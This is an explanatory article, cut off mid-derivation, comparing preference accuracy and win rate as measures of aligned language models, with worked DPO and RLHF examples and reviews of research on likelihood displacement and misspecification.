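# Accuracy versus generative quality as metrics for evaluating aligned language models

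## What do preference accuracy and generation quality measure?

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. The model can already write fluent text, and developers adjust it to write the kind of answer people prefer. They learn these preferences from comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two answers, and a label for the better one.

Developers can evaluate an aligned language model by its preference accuracy or its generation quality. Preference accuracy is how often the model, or a scoring model that helps to train it, ranks the preferred answer first in recorded comparisons. Generation quality is how good the model's new answers are. It is usually measured by win rate, the probability that a judge prefers the model's answer to another model's answer to the same prompt. The two measures often don't move together, even though a model that can tell a good answer from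 a bad one might be expected to write good ones. One reason is that preference accuracy is computed from recorded answers rather than from new ones the model writes.

### One prompt through the pipeline

A model trained only on internet text may well continue the prompt "How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge?" with three more questions about rice instead of answering it. Developers therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 such prompts for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model.

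The fine-tuned model is a probability distribution over answers, which researchers call the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, written π(y | x) for answer y to prompt x. These products are tiny, so researchers use their logarithms, which they get by adding the log-probabilities of the tokens. A log-probability of −62 is ordinary for a 60-token answer.

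Next the developers sample two answers from the fine-tuned model. Suppose one answer is 60 tokens long, says three or four days, and explains how to cool the rice first. The other is 40 tokens long and says two weeks, as long as the rice smells fine. A human labeller picks the longer answer. The prompt, the winner and the loser form a preference pair, which the developers add to a dataset of thousands.

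Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) noted in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the vast majority of preference datasets at the time either had one rater per pair or published only the aggregate verdict. The labels therefore don't distinguish a pair that split the raters evenly from one on which they all agreed.

Learning from such labels takes an assumption about where they come from. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

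P(A beats B | x) = exp r(x, A) / [exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)] = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Bradley-Terry is a strong assumption, and real raters may not satisfy it. In an example from *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025), raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. Bradley-Terry then implies that they prefer A to C about 78% of the time.

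### Training on the pair: RLHF or DPO

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developers first train a separate reward model. It is often a copy of the fine-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Writing w for the winner and l for the loser, training minimises the average over the dataset of

−log σ( r(x, w) − r(x, l) )

which is small when the winner outscores the loser by a wide margin. Then comes the reinforcement learning proper. The policy writes fresh answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) moves probability towards the high-scoring answers. The quantity to maximise is

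average reward of the policy's own answers − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference model π_ref is normally the fine-tuned model that this stage starts from. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over answers sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the policy moves probability to answers that the reference model rarely gives. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

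Penalizing drift from the reference model makes sense because the reward model learned from answers like that model's and may be wrong about very different text. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats KL divergence as a budget and compares training methods by the quality they reach for the same amount of drift.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution for any given reward:

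π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation can run the other way and give the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. What remains is a formula for the labeller's choice that contains nothing except the policy and the reference model. Fitting it to the labels gives the DPO loss:

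L_DPO = −average of log σ( β log [ π(w | x) / π_ref(w | x) ] − β log [ π(l | x) / π_ref(l | x) ] )

The implicit reward of an answer is β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]. Training raises the implicit reward of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs where the rejected answer currently has the higher implicit reward. In effect, the policy learns to classify pairs. Training reuses the same recorded pairs, and the policy generates no text during it.

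The pairs don't have to come from the model being trained. Rafailov and colleagues expected developers to reuse public datasets whose answers another model had written. They proposed fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred answers first in that case, to reduce the mismatch between it and the model that wrote them.

Answers are on-policy if they are sampled from the model being trained or evaluated, and off-policy otherwise. PPO learns from on-policy answers by design, while standard DPO learns from a fixed dataset, which is either off-policy from the start or becomes so as soon as the model changes. But the choice of answers is separate from the choice of loss function. Tang and colleagues trained with a close relative of the DPO loss, once on a fixed dataset and once on answers sampled from the model as it changed, keeping the rest of the loss the same.

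### Three accuracies on recorded answers

Every preference accuracy is the share of recorded pairs in which some score puts the winner above the loser. What varies is the score.

Likelihood ranking accuracy uses the policy's own probabilities. A pair counts as correct when

π(w | x) > π(l | x)

(Chen and colleagues also count an exact tie as correct, which hardly ever matters.) Chen and colleagues consider this version more important in practice than implicit reward accuracy because π is the distribution from which the model samples. But they use it to study how training works and do not recommend it as a measure of model quality.

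Preference accuracy depends on answer length. Each further token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, so long answers tend to have low probabilities regardless of quality, yet the preferred answer in preference data is usually the longer one. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens corrects for this, but it is unclear how to sample from the length-normalised likelihood, so the corrected accuracy describes a distribution that no one uses to generate text.

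Implicit reward accuracy uses the comparison inside the DPO loss. A pair counts as correct when

log [ π(w | x) / π_ref(w | x) ] > log [ π(l | x) / π_ref(l | x) ]

Implicit reward accuracy measures how training changed the model. The policy gets a pair right if training increased the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's, even if the rejected response is still far more probable. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so all the log-ratios are zero and there is no ordering to score. Likelihood ranking accuracy, by contrast, is defined for the reference model.

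Reward model accuracy concerns the separate scoring model of RLHF. A pair counts as correct when

r(x, w) > r(x, l)

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward model's accuracy with respect to a stated distribution over pairs of answers. Accuracy therefore depends on which prompts and answers are used to measure it. During RLHF, the reward model scores on-policy answers, which are generated by the model being trained, while the answers in a benchmark come from other models. Razin and colleagues warn that benchmark accuracy may mislead when the two sets of answers differ substantially.

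### Why accuracy is attractive

All three accuracies take little compute because the answers already exist and only need to be scored, without generating text or using a judge. The reference model's probabilities can be computed once and stored. Scoring the same model on the same pairs again also gives the same result, apart from small numerical noise.

DPO makes it even more tempting to rely on accuracy, because its loss is a smooth version of implicit reward accuracy. The values needed to compute that accuracy are already in memory at each training step, so the software can report it with almost no extra computation.

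Benchmarks for reward models use the same arithmetic. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 prompts across chat, safety and reasoning, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. In many of them the rejected answer has a checkable fault, such as a bug in a program. A reward model scores each answer separately, and the pair counts as a win if the chosen answer scores higher, so guessing gives 50%. For DPO models, the benchmark uses the implicit reward as the score. The leaderboard ranks more than 80 models of both types, so a single column contains reward model accuracy for some entries and implicit reward accuracy for others.

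What counts as a good score depends on the pairs. Lambert and colleagues built new pairs partly because accuracy on older test sets had a known ceiling of 60 to 70%, owing to disagreement among the annotators. A score of 68% could be close to the best possible on those older sets but would be mediocre on pairs with a checkable fault. In the successor benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the reward model mostly has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The questions are also harder, and models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original benchmark.

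### Win rate needs fresh answers

Win rate starts from answers that do not exist yet. Its definition is an average over three things:

win rate = average of P(y beats y′ | x), with x from the prompts, y from the policy and y′ from the comparison model

To estimate the win rate, evaluators draw prompts, sample an answer to each from both models, show the two answers to a judge and count the wins. The judge may be a person, a language model with grading instructions, or a strong scoring model. Tang and colleagues used 2,048 prompts and a fixed opponent. With that many prompts, the uncertainty from chance alone is about two percentage points either way when the models are evenly matched.

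A win rate is always relative to an opponent. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the equally large GPT-3 85% of the time (± 3 points). The figure fell to 71% (± 4) when the researchers gave GPT-3 a few worked examples in its prompt, even though InstructGPT itself had not changed.

Zhang and Ranganath make the best formal case for win rate. They set two conditions for an evaluation that respects preference data. First, when there is one prompt and one answer from each side, the score must rise with the probability that raters prefer the model's answer. Second, each comparison must count in proportion to how often the prompt, the model's answer and the opponent's answer occur. They prove that the only evaluations that meet both conditions are win rate and variants of it that apply an increasing transformation to the preference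 probabilities.

Accuracy on recorded pairs does not account for how often the policy would write each answer, so an answer it would write once in a billion attempts counts as much as one it writes every day. However, the theorem assumes the raters' true preferences. An actual evaluation uses a judge instead, and the theorem does not guarantee that the judge is reliable.

### The rice pair by hand

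Suppose the reference model assigns a log-probability of −70 to the winning answer about rice and −56 to the losing one. After preference training, the policy assigns them −62 and −55.

| Score | Winner (60 tokens) | Loser (40 tokens) | Agrees with the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood under the policy | −62 | −55 | No |
| Implicit reward, before multiplying by β | −62 + 70 = +8 | −55 + 56 = +1 | Yes |
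| Length-normalised likelihood | −62 / 60 = −1.03 | −55 / 40 = −1.38 | Yes |

The policy ranks the pair incorrectly by likelihood. Its log-probability is 7 higher for the loser than for the winner, which makes the loser about 1,100 times as probable. Under the reference model the gap was 14, which made the loser about 1.2 million times as probable. Because training halved the log-probability gap, implicit reward accuracy counts the pair as correct. The DPO loss also improves, falling from 0.69 to 0.40 on this pair with β at 0.1, a common setting.

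The length-normalised score also ranks the pair correctly, but not because of training. The reference model already ranked the pair correctly, with scores of −1.17 for the winner and −1.40 for the loser.

A reward model would add a fourth verdict, but we can't calculate that verdict or a win rate from these log-probabilities. The policy's chance of writing the winning answer word for word is e^(−62), roughly one in 10^27, and its chance of writing the losing answer is about one in 10^24. Someone who asks this model about rice will get some other text, and a win rate would measure the quality of that text.

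A reported "accuracy" therefore can't be interpreted unless the report specifies which version it is. For example, the sample log in Thinking Machines' *DPO guide*, the instructions for a commercial training service, has a line labelled only "accuracy", with the value 0.568627. The guide explains below the log that this is implicit reward accuracy, and the value corresponds to 145 of 255 pairs. The loss in the same log is 0.684, barely under the 0.693 at which DPO starts, so those 145 pairs count as correct although the policy has hardly changed.

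Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for an open-source training tool, uses the clearer label "rewards/accuracies" for the same quantity. It also lists "mean_token_accuracy", which measures the share of tokens in the preferred answer that match the model's top prediction and does not compare answers.

Even the term "likelihood ranking accuracy" can be ambiguous, because the score can change when likelihoods are normalised for length. Chen and colleagues found surprisingly low accuracy in several released models, including Zephyr 7B DPO, which ordered 42% of the pairs in one validation set correctly by raw likelihood and 54% after length normalisation.

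## Why can a model rank answer pairs correctly and still write worse answers?

A preference pair constrains only the ratio between the probabilities the policy assigns to the two answers. Both probabilities are tiny for answers of ordinary length, so the policy almost always writes something else. Preference training can correct the ratio while those other answers get better, stay the same or get worse.

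In an invented example, a prompt has one recorded winning answer, one recorded losing answer, and many unrecorded answers, some good and some bad. The recorded answers are far more probable than real ones would be, to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Answers | Probability before training | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded winner (good) | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| Recorded loser (bad) | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
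| Other good answers | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Other bad answers | 0.37 | 0.6959 |
| All good answers | 0.61 | 0.304 |

Before training, the rejected answer was twice as probable as the preferred one. After training, the preferred answer is 40 times as probable as the rejected one, so the pair counts as correct under likelihood ranking accuracy. It also counts as correct under implicit reward accuracy, because the preferred answer's probability fell by a factor of 2.5 and the rejected answer's by a factor of 200. With β at 0.1, the DPO loss on the pair falls from 0.69 to 0.50.

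Yet the share of good answers has halved, from 61% to 30%. Suppose a judge always prefers a good answer to a bad one and otherwise declares a tie. The new model beats the old one in 11.9% of comparisons, ties in 45.7% and loses the rest. If a tie counts as half a win, its win rate is 34.7%.

This can't be detected from the pair's numbers alone. If the winner and loser had ended at these same probabilities but the other good answers had risen to 0.80, the loss and both accuracies would be unchanged, but the win rate would be 59.7%. With those two probabilities fixed, the win rate can be anywhere from 20% to 69%.

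The RLHF objective does depend on the other answers, because it averages over the answers the policy writes. With a reward of 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones, and β again at 0.1, the objective falls from 0.61 to 0.28. Maximising it would not have produced the change.

DPO training can make a model write worse answers because one set of weights produces every probability, so an update aimed at two answers also changes the probabilities of answers that nobody compared. If the model instead stored a separate adjustable score for every answer, training on this pair would raise the winner's score, lower the loser's by the same amount and leave all other scores alone. By the time the winner was 40 times as probable as the loser, good answers would have risen to 65%. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) includes a formal analysis of a single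 training step, in which an answer absent from the data receives no preference signal. Any change in such an answer's probability in a real network is therefore a side effect of training on other answers.

### An older example from image generation

Researchers working on image generators found the same gap a decade earlier. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) examined three common criteria: the average log-likelihood of unseen images, an approximation of it called the Parzen window estimate, and how realistic the generated images look. They concluded that the three are largely independent for high-dimensional data.

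Their main argument mixes an excellent model of images, p, with a terrible one, q, that produces white noise. The mixture samples from p 1% of the time and from q 99% of the time, so almost all its samples are noise. But it gives any image at least a hundredth of the probability that p does, so its log-likelihood is lower than p's by at most log 100, or 4.61. That loss is small by comparison with the differences between competing models, which can be in the thousands even for images of 32 by 32 pixels.

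Conversely, a model that stores its training images and reproduces them with imperceptible noise makes convincing pictures, yet gives unseen images very low probability. The Parzen estimate, which is computed from generated samples, can even rank a crude model above the true distribution. On handwritten digits, a simple clustering model scored 313, while samples from the true distribution scored 243.

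Classification is the closest parallel to preference accuracy. To classify a real image, the mixture model calculates which component probably produced it. The image is so much more probable under p than under the noise distribution q that q has a negligible effect on the result. The mixture therefore classifies about as well as p alone, although 99% of its samples are useless.

The same construction works for text. Suppose a good language model gives a recorded winner a log-probability of −55 and the loser −62. A mixture uses this model for 1% of its answers and picks tokens at random for the other 99%, so 99 out of 100 answers are gibberish. Picking at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 gives a 60-token answer a log-probability of about −690, so the random component adds almost nothing to the probability of either recorded answer. The mixture's log-probabilities are −59.6 and −66.6, and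 it ranks the pair the same way the good model does.

These constructions prove that good performance on one criterion doesn't guarantee good performance on another, but not that the criteria disagree among models people actually train. Theis and colleagues cite a 2013 study that found a correlation between likelihood and how well samples fooled human observers. That study used small image patches and models all trained with the same objective, and Theis and colleagues warn that the correlation may vanish in a different set of models.

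### Where the lost probability goes

The practical question is whether ordinary preference training moves probability to bad answers. Several groups had noticed by 2024 that DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred answer, and Tang and colleagues saw this too. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this effect likelihood displacement and defined it as a fall in both the training loss and the average log-probability of the preferred answers.

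A drop in the preferred answer's probability is benign if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, such as the same advice in other words. Razin and colleagues call this displacement catastrophic when the probability moves to much worse answers, such as ones with the opposite meaning.

Earlier work attributed the fall in the preferred answer's probability to limited model capacity, long answers, large datasets or the preceding fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues tested these explanations by training on one prompt at a time, with two possible answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to respond with a single token such as Yes, Sure, No or Never. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens, then trained each with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this ten times. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during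 training, averaged over the ten runs.

| Model | Trained to prefer | Winner's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah, variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, variants of Sure |

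The steepest fall, in the third row, is harmless because the probability moved to "yes" with different capitalisation or a leading space. In the first row, by contrast, a model that learned to prefer No to Never became much more likely to answer Yes. The effect also appeared when the researchers skipped the fine-tuning and when they replaced DPO with a related loss.

This happens because of how a language model scores tokens. At each position, the model computes an internal state, which is a long list of numbers. Each token in the vocabulary also has a list. To score a token, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Training on a pair of one-token answers pushes the internal state in the direction of the winner's list minus the loser's list. This also raises or lowers every other token's score, depending on how well its list matches that direction.

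An example with two invented numbers per token shows how Yes can gain the most. The first number represents agreement and the second mildness, with No at (−1, 1), Never at (−2, −1) and Yes at (1, 1). No minus Never is (1, 2). Along that direction, the score of Never changes by −4, that of No by +1 and that of Yes by +3. Subtracting Never from No removes the negative meaning they share, and the remaining difference favours Yes.

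For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity from a simplified model of training, in which the internal states are free to move independently. They call it the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. With H_w for the sum of the internal states along the winner and H_l for the sum along the loser,

CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w

A higher CHES score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly, and the theory predicts a larger fall in the winner's probability. To test this, researchers sorted two public preference datasets by CHES, took groups of 512 pairs from five points between the lowest and highest scores, and trained a model on each group. On UltraFeedback, one of the two datasets, ranking the groups by CHES gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how much the winner's probability fell. Training on the groups with low scores raised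 the winner's probability. An earlier proposed measure, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict the effect.

DPO also tends to lower the loser's probability because a small shift there can change the ratio greatly. In the toy case, cutting the loser's probability from 0.02 to 0.0001 moves less than two percentage points but changes the ratio 200-fold. Raising the winner's probability could not do the same, since that probability would have to reach 2. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) describes an earlier analysis of the DPO gradient, which found that DPO tends to lower dispreferred answers first and depends strongly on the fine-tuned model from which training starts.

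### When the preferred answer is a refusal

The more worrying experiment by Razin and colleagues used full-length answers and a real safety task. They took two models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more. For each unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, they sampled two answers from the model and had a judge model label each as a refusal or not. They marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals and used a small reward model to break ties. Then they trained the models on these pairs with DPO.

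Refusal rates fell along with the loss. On the training prompts, Gemma's dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The researchers had not tried to preserve helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop in refusals.

The composition of the data can explain the drop in refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both sampled answers were refusals. These pairs are like the No and Never example, but with longer answers. As the policy learns to prefer one refusal to another, probability shifts from refusals in general to compliance. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, also lowered the refusal rate.

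These answers came from the model itself, so starting with on-policy data did not prevent the failure. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores did prevent it, and the refusal rate went up instead of down. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the winning answer's probability also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less than the filtering did. Training on human-labeled answers from a varied set of other models caused no displacement.

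This is strong evidence that a model's behaviour can get worse while its pair loss improves. The result depends less on a judge's biases because a refusal is easier to recognise than a small difference in quality. It is less clear how often this happens, since the models were small by current standards and were trained for a single narrow aim. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO had improved general instruction following in many projects, which suggests that displacement there is often benign. They also could not predict which answers would gain the lost probability for general prompts.

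Later papers have confirmed that the winner's probability can fall, but they offer less support for the catastrophic outcome. *ACPO* (2026) reports that in models that process both images and text, the winner's implicit reward under standard DPO rose at first, then fell markedly after about 1,000 steps. The loser's reward was pushed down too, so the gap between them came largely from suppressing the loser. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both answers towards zero, and looks for loss functions that avoid it. As recently as September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still treated displacement as an open problem and linked it to pairs whose two answers the model represents similarly.

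### What the win rate theorem settles

A score that did not reflect the damage in the toy case must be weighting answers wrongly, and the two conditions behind Zhang and Ranganath's win rate theorem make this precise. The first is that comparing the policy's answer with another answer gives a score of h(P), where P is the probability that raters prefer the policy's answer and h is some increasing function.

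The second condition, that comparisons count as often as they occur, is formally a requirement on mixtures. If a policy behaves like model 1 in a fraction a of cases and like model 2 in the rest, its score must be the average of their scores, weighted by those fractions. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of opponents. The proof uses the fact that every policy over a discrete set of answers is a mixture of policies that each give a single answer. The second condition therefore reduces any evaluation to comparisons between single answers, and the first condition fixes the value of each comparison. The result is the win rate formula with h applied to each preference probability.

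Likelihood ranking accuracy breaks the mixture condition in the toy case. The old policy scores 0 on the pair and the new one scores 1. A policy that used each half the time would give the winner a probability of 0.007 and the loser 0.01005, so it would score 0 instead of the 0.5 the condition requires. Its win rate, however, would be exactly halfway between those of the two policies.

The theorem does not specify h, and the choice can change which model ranks first. Suppose raters prefer model A's answer to the opponent's with probability 0.60 on every prompt. For model B, the probability is 0.99 on 30% of prompts and 0.40 on the rest. Model A has the higher ordinary win rate, 60% against 57.7%. If h is the log-odds, log[P / (1 − P)], model B has the higher score, 1.09 against 0.41. Both evaluations meet both conditions. Zhang and Ranganath prove that when preferences follow Bradley-Terry,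 the best possible policy is the same for every h and every opponent, but this result does not determine how two imperfect models rank.

The mixture condition also reflects a choice about which goals matter. It is reasonable for a user who reads one answer per prompt, but it excludes goals that don't average this way, such as the chance that at least one of ten samples is good. An evaluation can violate the conditions and still correlate with win rate across a given set of models, so the theorem alone can't show whether accuracy is a useful predictor, which requires an experiment.

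Lowering the DPO loss doesn't necessarily raise the win rate either. Zhang and Ranganath constructed cases where it doesn't, even when training always uses fresh answers and exact preferences. In one case with three possible answers, raters prefer the best to the middle one 90% of the time and the middle one to the worst 60% of the time. The starting model gives the three answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40.

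| Policy | Best | Middle | Worst | DPO loss | Win rate over start | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Second | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

The first policy has the lower loss, but it wins slightly less often and has drifted slightly further. Although these differences are small, they show that a lower loss doesn't guarantee a better policy. This happens because DPO's formula for the labeller's choice matches the true preferences only once the policy has reached its target. Until then, the loss measures the formula's error rather than the quality of the answers.

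Even when win rate is the right objective, optimising it directly can produce a worse model. When Zhang and Ranganath trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model this way, RLHF fell well short of the win rates their theory predicted. One variant had access to the same preference judge used in the final evaluation, yet its win rate against its own starting model was only 35%. They attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of optimisation, since variants with lower training loss tended to have higher win rates.

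### When the model cannot express the right preferences

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so it can't represent some distributions. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) studied what DPO does when the network can't express the true reward. DPO then learns the closest implicit reward that the network can express, where the measure of closeness gives more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data.

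Their example has three answers, here called A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. This policy can't raise A's probability without lowering B's.

Now suppose that nearly all the comparisons in the dataset are between A and C. Raters prefer A, as they should, about 73% of the time. To fit these labels DPO has to increase θ, which lowers the probability of B, the best answer, although hardly anyone compared it with anything. If most comparisons are between A and B instead, θ moves the other way. With β at 2 the results are:

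| Policy | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.00 |
| After mostly A–C comparisons | 50.6% | 18.6% | 30.7% | 1.88 |
| After mostly A–B comparisons | 25.4% | 41.9% | 32.7% | 2.09 |

In the second row, the policy has reversed the true preference between A and B, and its average reward is lower than when it started. A held-out test set with the same mix of pairs would not reveal this, because the policy still ranks A above C. That ranking agrees with 73% of the labels, and no model can do better on labels that noisy.

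More data would not fix this failure, because the example already assumes unlimited labels that follow Bradley-Terry exactly. A better optimiser or a starting model that covers all the answers would not fix it either. The failure therefore differs from likelihood displacement, which depends on the path of training. RLHF with an accurate reward model would avoid it, because RLHF scores the policy's own answers, and raising θ lowers their average reward.

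A policy with one parameter is an extreme case, and the general results of Gopalan and colleagues rely on an approximation that holds when β is large enough to keep the policy close to where it started. Their experiments give these results some practical support. They added auxiliary variables to the DPO loss to absorb the part of the reward that the network can't express, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback with and without them. They scored the models' generated answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. The original model got 25.4% right, the DPO model 27.1% and the modified version 39.3%. On law questions, DPO lowered the score from 27.3% to 23.6%. The modified version's gain doesn't prove that limited expressiveness caused DPO's lower score, since the extra variables may help training in other ways.

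### How far the equivalence with RLHF holds

Developers often justify DPO by its equivalence to RLHF, which might suggest that a well-trained DPO policy must at least prefer the winners. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that this depends on the reference model. Write δ for the log-probability of the winner minus that of the loser. The exact solution of the RLHF objective satisfies

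δ of the optimal policy = δ of the reference model + (reward of winner − reward of loser) / β

If the reference model favours the loser strongly enough, the right-hand side stays negative and even the optimal policy gives the loser the higher probability.

For the pair of answers about cooked rice, the reference model's δ was −14. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy would make the winner more probable than the loser only if the reward gap exceeded 1.4, which means more than 80% of raters would have to choose the winner. If 73% choose it, the gap is 1 and the optimal δ is −4, so the loser is still about 55 times as probable as the winner.

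Training can raise δ above its value under the reference model and still leave it negative. Yang and colleagues call this region the "undesirable solution space" and argue that DPO can get stuck there because its gradient weakens as the pair improves. In this example the gradient does weaken, but only moderately. The factor that scales it falls from 0.50 at the start to 0.20 when the two answers become equally likely. As a remedy, Yang and colleagues add a constraint that pushes the policy to rank the winner first in absolute terms.

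Their theorem goes further and states that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives only if the optimal policy prefers every winner. This seems too strong, because the derivation of DPO uses only the change in δ from the reference model, and the formula for that change is valid whether the final δ is positive or negative. With unlimited Bradley-Terry labels and a policy that can express any distribution, DPO would also end at −4 on the rice pair. Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF prefers the loser in such cases and that this is the optimal balance between reward and drift. So the two objectives can be equivalent even when their shared optimal policy ranks a recorded pair incorrectly.

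## Why can a model write good answers and still rank answer pairs badly?

Likelihood ranking accuracy can fail to separate a good chat model from a poor one. In 2024 Chen and colleagues computed it for a range of openly available models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF for conversation, and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019 that was not trained to follow instructions. The table gives some of the results on AlpacaFarm, a set of pairs that several people judged, and on the test pairs of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations with an assistant.

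| Model | AlpacaFarm | AlpacaFarm, length-normalised | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.1% | 53.0% | 46.3% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40.2% | 53.4% | 46.2% |
| Tulu 2 7B | 41.9% | 53.2% | 46.7% |
| Tulu 2 7B after DPO | 42.1% | 53.4% | 46.1% |
| Zephyr 7B before DPO | 41.5% | 54.5% | 46.2% |
| Zephyr 7B after DPO | 42.1% | 54.3% | 46.5% |

Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-2 both rank 40.2% of AlpacaFarm pairs correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing, although hardly anyone would choose GPT-2 as an assistant. DPO changed the scores of Tulu 2 and Zephyr by less than one point. The samples contained at most 1,000 pairs, so differences this small could be due to chance.

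On test pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, which takes its labels from Reddit votes, every model ranked 23 to 25% of pairs correctly by raw likelihood. On one synthetic dataset, most of the 7B models ranked 75 to 80% correctly. The low scores don't mean that the chat models wrote badly. The policies that Tang and colleagues trained on fresh answers also ranked fewer than half of their pairs correctly, yet they wrote better answers than policies trained on a fixed dataset.

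### How much error perfect training would correct

One reason for the low scores is that preference training starts from the reference model's ranking and corrects it only up to a limit. The limit, in log-probability, is the reward gap divided by β. If α is the share of raters who prefer the winner, the reward gap under Bradley-Terry is log[ α / (1 − α) ], so the optimal policy π* satisfies

π*(w | x) / π*(l | x) = [ π_ref(w | x) / π_ref(l | x) ] · [ α / (1 − α) ]^(1/β)

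Suppose 70% of raters prefer the winner and β is 0.1. The odds are 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33, and raising them to the tenth power gives about 4,800, or 8.5 nats (a nat is a difference of one in natural log-probability, or a factor of about 2.7 in probability). Perfect training corrects the order only if the loser's log-probability under the reference model exceeds the winner's by less than 8.5 nats. In the rice example, each token lowered the winning answer's log-probability by more than one nat on average, so eight extra tokens could be enough to exceed the limit.

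Chen and colleagues used this formula to calculate an idealised ranking accuracy, the score that perfect training on the true preferences would give. They tried five values of β from 0.01 to 10 on AlpacaFarm, a dataset that records four people's votes on each pair. With raw likelihood, the median idealised accuracy was 93 to 99%, while four released chat models scored 40 to 42%. With length normalisation, the medians were 73 to 98% and the models scored 53 to 54%.

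The real shortfall is probably smaller. A unanimous vote gives infinite odds, so the researchers replaced the losing answer's zero share with 0.001, which makes the odds about 1,000 to 1. At a β of 0.1, training could then correct an error of up to 69 nats. If 90% of a larger group of raters preferred the winner, the limit would be only 22 nats.

The lowest idealised accuracies are also hard to reconcile with the formula. At a β of 10, preference odds as high as 1,000 to 1 correct a log-likelihood gap of only 0.7 nats, so accuracy should stay close to the reference model's. None of the models tested ranked more than about 42% of these pairs correctly by raw likelihood, yet the lowest idealised accuracy reported for Zephyr is 90%. The developers of the released models also may not have trained them on AlpacaFarm's pairs.

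### How the loss falls while the ranking stays wrong

Training runs give more direct evidence, because they show what happens to the very pairs a model trains on. Let δ again be the winner's log-probability minus the loser's under the policy, and let c be the reference model's error, meaning the loser's log-probability minus the winner's. The DPO loss on the pair is

−log σ( β (δ + c) )

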